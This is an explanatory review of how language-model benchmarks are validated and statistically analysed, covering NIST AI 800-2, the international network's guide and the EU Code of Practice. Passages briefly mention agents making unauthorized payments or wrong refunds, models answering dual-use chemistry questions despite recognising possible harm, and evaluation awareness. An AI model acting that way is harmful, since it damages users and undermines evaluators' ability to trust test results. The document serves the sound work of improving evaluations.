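Psychologists call an attribute they can't measure directly, such as intelligence, a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about that attribute. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews the construct validity of language model benchmarks. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

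The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that didn't present a relevant benchmark, which left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Tasks came only from easily available datasets in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly from such datasets in another 27.0%. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

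These percentages are less exact than they look. A second reviewer answered the same questions for 46 of the papers, and the average kappa was 0.524, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are influential.

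### The checklist in *Measuring what Matters*

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of 27 items in eight parts:

| Part | What the builder should do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise, operational definition; state its scope and what it excludes; measure any components separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills; assess the effect of format rules; validate automatic parsing of answers |
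| Construct a representative dataset | Sample tasks that represent the whole task space; verify their quality; include variations that tend to trip up language models |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Document any reuse; analyse the older dataset; compare results on both versions; explain the changes |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for it; keep a held-out set; investigate whether source material appears in common training data |
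| Compare models statistically | Report the sample size and justify its power; give uncertainty estimates; describe any human raters; allow for real disagreement between them |
| Analyse errors | Study common failures; check whether they come from something other than the phenomenon; discuss any resulting bias in the scores |
| Justify construct validity | Show real-world relevance; explain the choice of tasks and metrics; compare similar benchmarks; discuss limitations |

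They suggest that builders publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skip. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has one item each on two of these matters, the link between task and ability (R.5) and statistical significance (R.10).

The part on representative data addresses benchmark questions that don't represent the ability being measured, a fault that careful grading can't reveal. For example, some benchmarks take questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

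Bean and colleagues also apply the checklist to GSM8K. They credit its builders with writing new questions, having people check them, and reporting variation over several runs. They would add a held-out set, an error analysis, and a way to separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning, since the problems require both. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but say that builders and users need to be clearer when they extend the claim to logical reasoning. The same scores are used for both claims, so validity depends on the claim as well as the test.

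Some of the checklist's items are exact, such as the one on reporting the sample size. The items on definitions and rationales matter most for construct validity, but the checklist contains no test of whether a definition is precise enough or a rationale clear enough.

### BetterBench

A year earlier, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) had assessed benchmark quality more broadly. Its 46 criteria come from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Fourteen concern a benchmark's design, and the rest concern its implementation, documentation and maintenance. A benchmark gets 15 points for each criterion it meets fully, 10 for each it meets partly, 5 for each it only mentions and 0 for the rest. At least two of the authors scored each benchmark independently and then agreed on a result.

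BetterBench assessed 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for large general-purpose models. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had the lowest average score, 5.5 points, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, got 11.0. On this scale, a score of 10 is reasonably good. The paper notes that AI companies had reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the builders had neither run the same model several times nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for replicating the published results, and another four had a script that covered only some of the results.

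Several design criteria come close to construct validity. Builders must define the concept they are testing, describe how it translates into the task, and explain how people should and shouldn't interpret the score. But Reuel and colleagues don't judge whether the task captures the concept, which they consider beyond their scope because it would take in-depth analysis by experts in each field. They also included only criteria that they and their interviewees agreed on, and left out considerations that depend on context or are hard for an outsider to assess. This made the scoring more consistent but excluded construct validity. A well-documented benchmark that measures the wrong thing could therefore score well, particularly since all criteria carry equal weight, so code comments count as much as statistical significance.

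### What "cyber capability" would have to mean

The hacking benchmark is an example of how to assess construct validity. Its challenges come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a small prepared system and retrieve a secret text, the "flag", as proof. If cyber capability is defined most narrowly, as the ability to solve such challenges, the benchmark measures it quite directly and the score of 60% needs no further interpretation.

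People who worry about cyber capability usually mean something broader than solving a security challenge, such as the ability to break into a company's network. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, notes that a single challenge typically isolates one skill, while real attacks may chain several vulnerabilities together. A real attacker also has to find a weakness without knowing that one exists, and often avoid being noticed.

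The score is a poor predictor of success at such attacks. If an attack has five steps and the model has an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the attack in 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of attempts. But an attacker who can retry each step, or choose the weakest of a thousand companies, might do far better than 60%. The benchmark contains no information about which case is closer to the truth.

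A builder who wanted to support the wider claim could work through the checklist. The builder would define an attack by listing its components, such as finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and moving on to other machines, then test each one separately and in combination. To measure only the phenomenon, the builder would separate refusals from failures. Competition challenges are also a convenience sample. They were written for human players, and solutions to many of them are online.

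The technical report argues that well-chosen challenges are a useful proxy. Some contain vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited in real software, and a structured series of challenges can imitate a chain of attack. *CyberFactory* (2026) is more critical of competition challenges and describes a benchmark that instead has agents reproduce 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. These tasks are closer to the work of finding flaws in software, but reproducing a vulnerability from a description is only part of an attack.

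Comparing scores across benchmarks can provide further evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two tests from the social sciences, using mathematical reasoning benchmarks as an example. Tests of the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that construct from others (discriminant validity). Models that do well on the hacking challenges should therefore also do well at reproducing real vulnerabilities. If their hacking scores correlated just as strongly with their scores on ordinary programming, the benchmark might be measuring programming ability instead. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both tests to 56 benchmarks. Both tests still require someone to decide beforehand which benchmarks should give similar results.

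### Accuracy on these items and on items like them

Even on the narrow definition, the model's 60% could mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the potential items similar to those.

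People occasionally want to know benchmark accuracy itself. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance. But the developer's claim is about generalized accuracy, since nobody needs to hack the 100 systems in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is less certain because another 100 challenges might have been easier or harder.

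Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplies the standard formulas. He treats the items as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population. If the benchmark has *n* items and the model attempts each one *K* times, the variance of its average score is:

Var(average score) = σ²_between / *n* + σ²_within / (*nK*)

The between-item variance, σ²_between, measures how much the model's probability of success differs from item to item. The within-item variance, σ²_within, measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same item. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the average score and generalized accuracy.

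Adding items shrinks both terms, because *n* is in both denominators. Repeating runs shrinks only the second, because *K* appears only there. Repeated runs average out random variation in the model's results on the benchmark's items, but they don't measure how it would do on other items. If the benchmark happens to contain too many easy items, the score will tend to overestimate performance beyond the benchmark, however many runs are averaged. When the claim is only about accuracy on the benchmark itself, the items are fixed, so the first term drops out and enough runs can remove nearly all the uncertainty.

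When each attempt either passes or fails, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is generalized accuracy. With one run on each of *n* items, the standard error is therefore √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 60% on 100 items, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 50% to 70%. Halving its width would take 400 items.

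How much repetition helps depends on how the total of 0.24 divides between the two variances. The table compares three imaginary models that all have an accuracy of 60% on 100 items:

| How the model behaves | Standard error, 1 run | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every item | 4.9 points | 1.5 points | 0 |
| Mixed, with both variances equal to 0.12 | 4.9 points | 3.6 points | 3.5 points |
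| Always solves 60% of items, never solves the rest | 4.9 points | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |

The scores of real agents vary both with the run and with the choice of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of six configurations of coding models, each in two harnesses, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Across its ten runs, each setup's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one run of this agent. Averaging ten runs would reduce that only to about 1.8, because most of the uncertainty about how the agent would do on similar bugs comes from the choice of the 500 tasks.

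Setting a model's temperature to zero reduces the randomness in how it picks words, but Miller advises against this because it also changes the behaviour under test. Bjarnason and colleagues confirm his concern. At temperature zero, the same agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, and its results still varied from run to run because the hardware and software that run a model introduce small differences.

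### Mistakes in calculating the error

Counting repeated answers to the same item as independent observations can make a score look more precise than it is. If a model solves the same 60 of 100 items in each of ten runs, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 points, but the correct figure is 4.9. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each item first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

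Related questions also make a score look more precise than it is. MGSM consists of mathematics questions translated into several languages, so a model that fails a question in French will probably fail it in German too. DROP asks many questions about each passage of text. Miller uses clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as one unit of the sample. On results from Anthropic's models, clustering roughly tripled the standard error for DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

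The opposite mistake is to discard information when comparing models. In the hacking example, the gap between 60% and 55% has a standard error of about 7 points if the evaluator treats the two scores as independent. But both models attempted the same challenges, and a challenge that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If the evaluator calculates the difference on each challenge and averages those differences, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the standard error falls to about 5 points, which is still too large for a 5-point lead to be good evidence that the first model is better.

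Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models than for estimating a single score. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once results are paired by item, the randomness in the models' answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of items. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level without pairing or repeated runs. Wang estimates that 2 to 4 points are enough with both.

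Detecting a small improvement can take many runs, and halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number needed. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies about 9 runs of SWE-bench Verified to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point.

### What mixed models add

An ordinary average uses only one model's results to estimate that model's accuracy. If 22 models have answered the same questions, the other 21 sets of answers contain information about which questions are hard. Generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which Keller and colleagues borrow from other fields, make use of it. In a simple version, each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer:

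log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is one model's probability of success on one question. If a model has a 60% chance on a question of average difficulty, the left side is about 0.41. On a question one unit harder, the left side is about −0.59, and the chance falls to about 36%. The method is called "mixed" because it treats some quantities, here the difficulties, as random draws from a population, which matches the idea of generalized accuracy.

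Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes the estimates of generalized accuracy as similar to ordinary averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. It also shows pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy may differ significantly while their generalized accuracy does not. An evaluator who hasn't chosen between the two measures could therefore use the same data to report either that one model is significantly more accurate or that the two don't differ significantly.

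The difficulty estimates can also expose problems in a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels are wrong.

A set of models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about tables of penguins and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their performance varied more between questions. By the variance formula, extra questions would reduce the variance of the score more on the penguin task than on the logic task, and extra runs would reduce it less.

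GLMMs give more precise estimates than averages do, but they rely on more assumptions, for instance that question difficulties follow a bell curve. The good results hold when the model is well specified, and NIST notes that the method provides some ways of checking this. The test used only question-and-answer benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about agents that work on long tasks with tools.

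### Agents with the same average

The first and last models in the standard-error table have the same accuracy, but a company would use them very differently. If a model always fails the same 40% of tasks, the company can learn which ones and give them to a person, but it can't do that if the model has a 40% chance of failing any task. This is the central argument of Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which reports on 14 models, over 500 benchmark runs and twelve measures of reliability.

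The full study is Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, whose conference version covers 15 models. They take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency has four measures: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, whether they use the same kinds of action, whether they take them in the same order, and whether they use similar amounts of time and money.
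- Robustness has three: how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rephrases the instructions.
- Predictability also has three, all of which compare the agent's stated confidence with its actual success.
- Safety has two: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and, after it finished, asked how confident it was. There were 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

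Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails counts as 1, and one that it passes half the time counts as 0. This average equals 1 − 4σ²_within, so it contains the same information as the second term of the variance formula. The model that succeeds 60% of the time on every item would get 0.04, and the one that always solves the same items would get 1. An agent that fails everything would also get 1, so consistency means little without accuracy. With only five runs, chance makes results look more uniform than they are, and the model that should get 0.04 would get about 0.23 on average.

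Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the task. The agents' confidence came to match their average success more closely, but on GAIA they did not improve at telling which tasks they had got right.

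Bjarnason and colleagues independently found that a model's results can vary between attempts at the same tasks. DeepSWE-preview, in the harness used for its training, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A developer could announce any of these three numbers as the model's score.

The argument for measuring reliability is stronger than the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy. That finding comes from two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, and from models released up to mid-2026. The overall score is an equal-weight average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and changing the weights would change the trends. The researchers exclude safety from the score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They also used only one harness per benchmark and acknowledge that another could have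 produced different results.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the harness matters. It defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences rather than the circumstances of the test. On nine agentic benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with its harness. It was between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, because some models gain more from a particular harness than others do.

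Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, for the same reason that unlimited runs don't make up for a small number of items. These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, but the difference between ranking models and ranking systems is large. The developer in the hacking example would have to decide whether the claim is about the model or about the model in its current harness.

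### Rules for the calculation, judgment for the claim

Most of the statistical advice can be written as rules. An evaluator should report the number of items and runs, average the runs for each item, group related items, and pair the items when comparing two models. Two analysts estimating the same quantity from the same item-level results should get the same standard error. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations with methods that, according to its documentation, are all decades old. Outsiders can also check the mathematics. Four readers spotted a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency in an early version of the Princeton study, and the researchers corrected it.

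The calculation still requires some judgment, for instance about which items are related or whether a GLMM fits the data, but the larger decisions come before it. Miller's formula assumes that the items are a random sample from some population, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. For the rest, "items like these" has no definite meaning until someone defines the population.

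A small standard error can be misleading if the test items are wrongly treated as a random sample. ConceptARC is a set of visual puzzles that tests abstract reasoning. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) introduced new puzzles, which the researchers wrote and judged to be no harder than the originals, and found that models did notably better on the originals, perhaps because they had met them in training. An evaluator who treated the original puzzles as a random sample of such puzzles could calculate the standard error correctly and still overestimate how well the models would do on new ones.

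Keller and colleagues want evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and what they assume about the items. An assessor can check whether they did. In the hacking example, the developer might state that the population is "challenges from capture-the-flag competitions" and the construct is "skill at solving them". That would justify the interval from 50% to 70%. People who know how such attacks work would have to judge whether this skill is close enough to the ability to attack a company, and they may disagree.

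## Official guidance from NIST, the International Network and the EU

Since early 2026, government institutes have published step-by-step guidance on how to get from the purpose of an evaluation to a claim that its results support. The US published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and an international network of government institutes then based its own guide on it. The EU's Code of Practice instead names properties that an evaluation must have.

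### The nine practices in NIST AI 800-2

The draft comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models with AI companies. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. Its nine practices fall into three stages:

| Stage | Practice | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and benchmarks | 1.1 Define the objectives | What to measure, and how people will use the result |
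| | 1.2 Select benchmarks | Whether each one measures the target directly or only stands in for it; risk of contamination |
| Implementation | 2.1 Design the protocol | Comparability, resemblance to real use, cost, and how far to optimize performance |
| | 2.2 Write the code | Good software engineering |
| | 2.3 Run and track | Records of results over time |
| | 2.4 Debug | Common bugs and how to find them |
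| Analysis and reporting | 3.1 Analyse the results | Uncertainty and its sources |
| | 3.2 Share details and data | Settings, results for single items, transcripts |
| | 3.3 Make qualified claims | Limits on what the results support |

Suppose a city wants a model to answer residents' questions about parking permits. In the first stage, its staff would write down that they want to measure how often the answers match the current rules and will use the result to choose between two models. A general-knowledge benchmark would be a poor proxy, so they might collect real questions. In the second stage, they would decide whether the model may search the web during the test. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers this choice particularly consequential, because a model with internet access may find the answers to the test. But if residents will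 use a model that can search, a test without search is less realistic. In the third stage, the staff would report a confidence interval and limit their claim to parking permits.

According to Smith, the draft recommends automated benchmarks for structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers. These benchmarks are less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people during the test. For example, a benchmark could more easily check whether a model quotes the right price for a permit than whether it calms an angry resident.

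Anyone can check whether the city's report includes a confidence interval, but it is harder to tell whether the interval covers the uncertainty that matters. According to Practice 3.1, an analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format, which can also change the score. An interval based on one wording of the questions doesn't show how much the score would change with other wordings, and the staff would have to judge how many to try.

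NIST marks some of its advice as "emerging", and it asked commenters which practices are emerging and which are already established. The emerging practices include measuring worst-case behaviour (under 1.1) and releasing transcripts (under 3.2). Worst-case behaviour is hard to measure because rare failures seldom appear in a test. If an agent makes an unauthorized payment in one of every 1,000 runs, the chance that it never does so in 500 test runs is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A company that ran the agent 10,000 times a day could expect about ten such payments each day. NIST has listed how to distinguish worst-case performance from average reliability as an open research question.

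NIST had apparently not finalized AI 800-2 by early December 2026. Its list of AI news includes several later documents but no final version, and the international guide of July 2026 still cites the initial draft.

### Comments on the draft

NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments it received, so the known ones are those that their authors released. They may not be representative.

Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability an objective alongside capability. They point out that NIST's general framework for managing AI risk already treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The framework defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Their study of agents shows that an average score doesn't measure reliability in this sense.

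The most practical disagreement is over repeated runs. The draft treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want several runs to be a basic requirement. An evaluator with 1,000 tasks could run each one once and estimate a success rate of 60% to within about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough for most purposes, so by the draft's reasoning there would be little need for more runs. But the evaluator would not know whether the agent would fail the same tasks again or different ones.

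However, running every task five times costs five times as much as running it once, even before adding tests with reworded instructions or failing tools. NIST recommends automated benchmarks partly for organizations with little time, expertise or money, so requiring repeated runs in every evaluation seems excessive. The case for requiring them is stronger for agents that act without supervision. The Princeton researchers similarly say that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work but too low when nobody does.

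They also want NIST to treat transcripts as necessary for judging an agent's safety, not just helpful for reproducing results. In their analysis of τ-bench transcripts, the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds, which the final scores did not reveal. They found that errors in a benchmark can distort reliability measures more than they distort accuracy. For example, if the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and says it is confident will look overconfident. An evaluator who adds reliability measures therefore needs a better grader.

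Eighteen civil rights and civil society organizations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), raised a different problem in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had used the draft to check for racial bias and steering in language models that recommend houses. Steering means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. NFHA concluded that the most consequential decisions come in the first stage. If the objective is only that the houses fit the buyer's budget and family size, a model could get a perfect score while sending Black and white buyers to different parts of the city.

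The letter asks NIST to add two kinds of discrimination to practice 1.1 for fields such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means different outputs for people who make identical requests but belong to different protected groups. An evaluator can test for it fairly exactly by sending the same request many times, changing only the buyer's stated race, and comparing the recommendations. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes, whatever the inputs. Testing for it takes more judgment, because someone has to decide which outcomes to compare and how large a gap matters. Under practice 1.2, evaluators would also record whether their benchmarks could detect such differences.

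In NFHA's trial, manual checks caught made-up content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also wants evaluators to plan for replacing the model used as a grader, because the evaluation would break if its provider withdrew it. Several of the letter's requests use words such as "require" and "mandatory", but voluntary guidance can't make anything mandatory.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluations, and asks NIST to address both certification and readers without technical training.

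### The International Network's guide

The International Network (NAAIMES) completed its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who test models made by other organizations, and assumes they will use existing benchmarks.

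The guide builds openly on the NIST draft. Its chapters on objectives, selection, protocol, code, running and debugging match practices 1.1 to 2.4 in order, and most refer readers to the draft for details. CAISI hosted the members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and the Network published a list of agreed practices the following February. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that their advice is right, although it shows that ten members could accept it.

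The guide also borrows from research by Bean and colleagues, whose paper is in its bibliography. Seven of the guide's instructions about what a benchmark measures closely match items in their checklist. They wrote the checklist for benchmark builders, who can explain why they chose their tasks, but a third-party evaluator has to work out those reasons from what the builders published.

Evaluators begin by stating why they are running the evaluation, because the purpose determines which metric to use. NAAIMES gives the example of software that screens job applicants. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong. One program selects 40 people, including 19 of the strong ones, so it finds 95% of the strong applicants (its recall), but fewer than half of its selections are strong (its precision). Another selects 10 people, all of them strong, so its precision is perfect but its recall is only 50%.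 Which program is better depends on whether the employer thinks it is worse to miss strong applicants or to select weak ones.

To select benchmarks, evaluators survey the public ones and document what each claims to measure and how well the evidence supports the claim. They should read some of the items where possible, and avoid benchmarks on which all the leading models score too high to be told apart. NAAIMES also warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy to score automatically. It recommends that they make automated grading a deliberate choice and compare the grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

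The guide says evaluators should grade all models in the same way. Whether to use the same prompts depends on the evaluation's purpose, and the guide gives separate advice on drawing out a model's full ability. It also recommends starting with small runs to catch bugs before paying for a large one.

The rules on logging are among the most concrete. Evaluators should keep the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the test environment, and a separate log for any model that acts as a judge. They should also record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. They should label each log as debugging, development or final test. Without these labels, an outsider couldn't tell whether a published score came from the planned final run or the best of several trials.

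Debugging continues throughout the evaluation. Evaluators read transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs, sort the failures into categories, and decide whether to repeat part of the test. If there are too many transcripts to read, they can use a language model to scan them, but should check its findings against human labels. The chapter also has brief advice on cheating and evaluation awareness, and an instruction to report standard errors or confidence intervals, perhaps because the guide has no chapter on analysis.

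The guide's steps don't include preregistration, in which researchers fix their methods before they collect data, although its glossary calls this best practice. The glossary describes a demanding version, in which evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and even draft reports before they get access to the model. The steps require evaluators to specify beforehand only what the evaluation is for, so an evaluator could follow every step and still choose the metric after seeing the results.

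NAAIMES also does not specify which steps an evaluator with few resources should do first. UK AISI describes a separate article on this by INESIA, France's evaluation institute. The article recommends working out what decision the results will inform and what results would change that decision, then starting with light tests to see whether more thorough ones are worthwhile.

### What the guide leaves out

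The guide excludes the following:

- how to build an evaluation
- how to interpret the results
- tests of safeguards, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as well as automated tests of refusals
- agentic evaluations, including long tasks and the use of tools
- expert assessments of whether a system performs specialized tasks at a professional level
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
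- human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than with, for example, an internet search
- open-world evaluations, an emerging method that tests AI in real settings instead of on fixed benchmarks

NAAIMES says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to other documents on agents, uplift studies and open-world evaluations. Its scope section gives no such references for the other five exclusions.

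A recent chemistry benchmark shows how much of a safety question these exclusions leave out. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. The guide would help an evaluator measure this accuracy well, for instance by checking the grader and keeping proper logs.

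Scale also found that models usually answered a question even when they recognized that it could have a harmful use. That finding concerns refusals and propensities, which are outside the guide's scope. The company's research lead said the project also aimed to study how much a novice could gain from a language model. Accuracy alone can't measure that gain. If novices succeed at a task 32% of the time with the model, it adds little if they succeed 30% of the time with a search engine, but a great deal if they succeed only 5% of the time with one. Only a study with people can distinguish these cases, and someone must then judge whether the gain is dangerous.

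The guide's narrow scope is reasonable because new third-party evaluators will probably run automated evaluations first, and governments could agree on these sooner than on harder kinds. But an evaluator could follow the whole guide and still have little basis for telling a government whether a model is safe to release. The exclusion of interpretation has the widest effect because it applies even to the automated tests that the guide covers.

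New guidance may soon narrow some of the gaps. The Network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

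### Three properties in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. As NAAIMES notes, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is true of the test setting and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. Broken tasks, weak graders and contamination threaten internal validity, so it includes much of what Zhu and colleagues call task and outcome validity. External validity means that the result is also evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that others who repeat the evaluation under the same conditions get consistent results.

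An evaluation can have one of these properties without the others. The do-nothing agent's score on τ-bench is perfectly reproducible but almost meaningless. Improving one can also weaken another. Cutting off internet access makes a test easier to repeat and harder to cheat on, but less like real use.

None of the three has an obvious pass mark, not even reproducibility, which sounds the most exact. Suppose one laboratory runs a model once on 100 tasks and reports 60%, and a second laboratory repeats the test and gets 52%. If the model's answers vary moderately between runs (a within-item variance of 0.12), the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. Whether the second laboratory reproduced the result depends on the tolerance, which should be set before the test.

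*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by Paskov and colleagues at the research organization RAND, tries to turn internal validity, external validity and reproducibility into working practices for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI). It collects suggestions for benchmarks and human uplift studies and arranges them by stage, from design to documentation. NAAIMES recommends it for uplift studies, where the three terms have fairly definite meanings. For internal validity, researchers can randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so that the groups don't differ in skill from the start. For external validity, the participants and tasks should resemble the people and activities that cause concern. For reproducibility, researchers can publish the instructions, time limits and scoring rules.

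Outsiders can easily verify that a study used random assignment, but it is harder to verify that its task resembles the real one. This is particularly true in studies of weapons, where researchers have to use a harmless substitute and experts may disagree about how similar it is. RAND's suggestions offer evaluators more guidance than the three terms alone, but they don't resolve that disagreement.

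### Who checks

AI 800-2 is voluntary, and NIST's announcement includes no way to check who follows it. Voluntary documents can still contain firm requirements. NIST explains in another draft, AI 300-1, on documenting AI systems, that "shall" binds only those who choose to claim conformity. A company that claims to conform without meeting a requirement is therefore making a false claim.

US government purchasing could give NIST's advice more force. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a partnership between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The two plan to write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt. GSA has separately drafted a contract clause on the government's right to evaluate the AI systems it buys. Companies that want federal contracts might then have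 to meet standards that are optional for everyone else. However, the partnership announcement doesn't commit agencies to following AI 800-2.

The International Network's guide is also voluntary, and it sets up no certification or inspection. RAND's document, as its title indicates, consists of suggestions.

The EU Code has more legal weight than the other documents because it is tied to the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the category for the most capable models, to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show it in another way. The European Commission supervises providers through its AI Office. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of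 a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public authority can therefore ask for evidence of validity under the Code, unlike under the other documents, but its staff will have to judge how much evidence is enough.

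## Drawing out what a model can do: written requirements for elicitation

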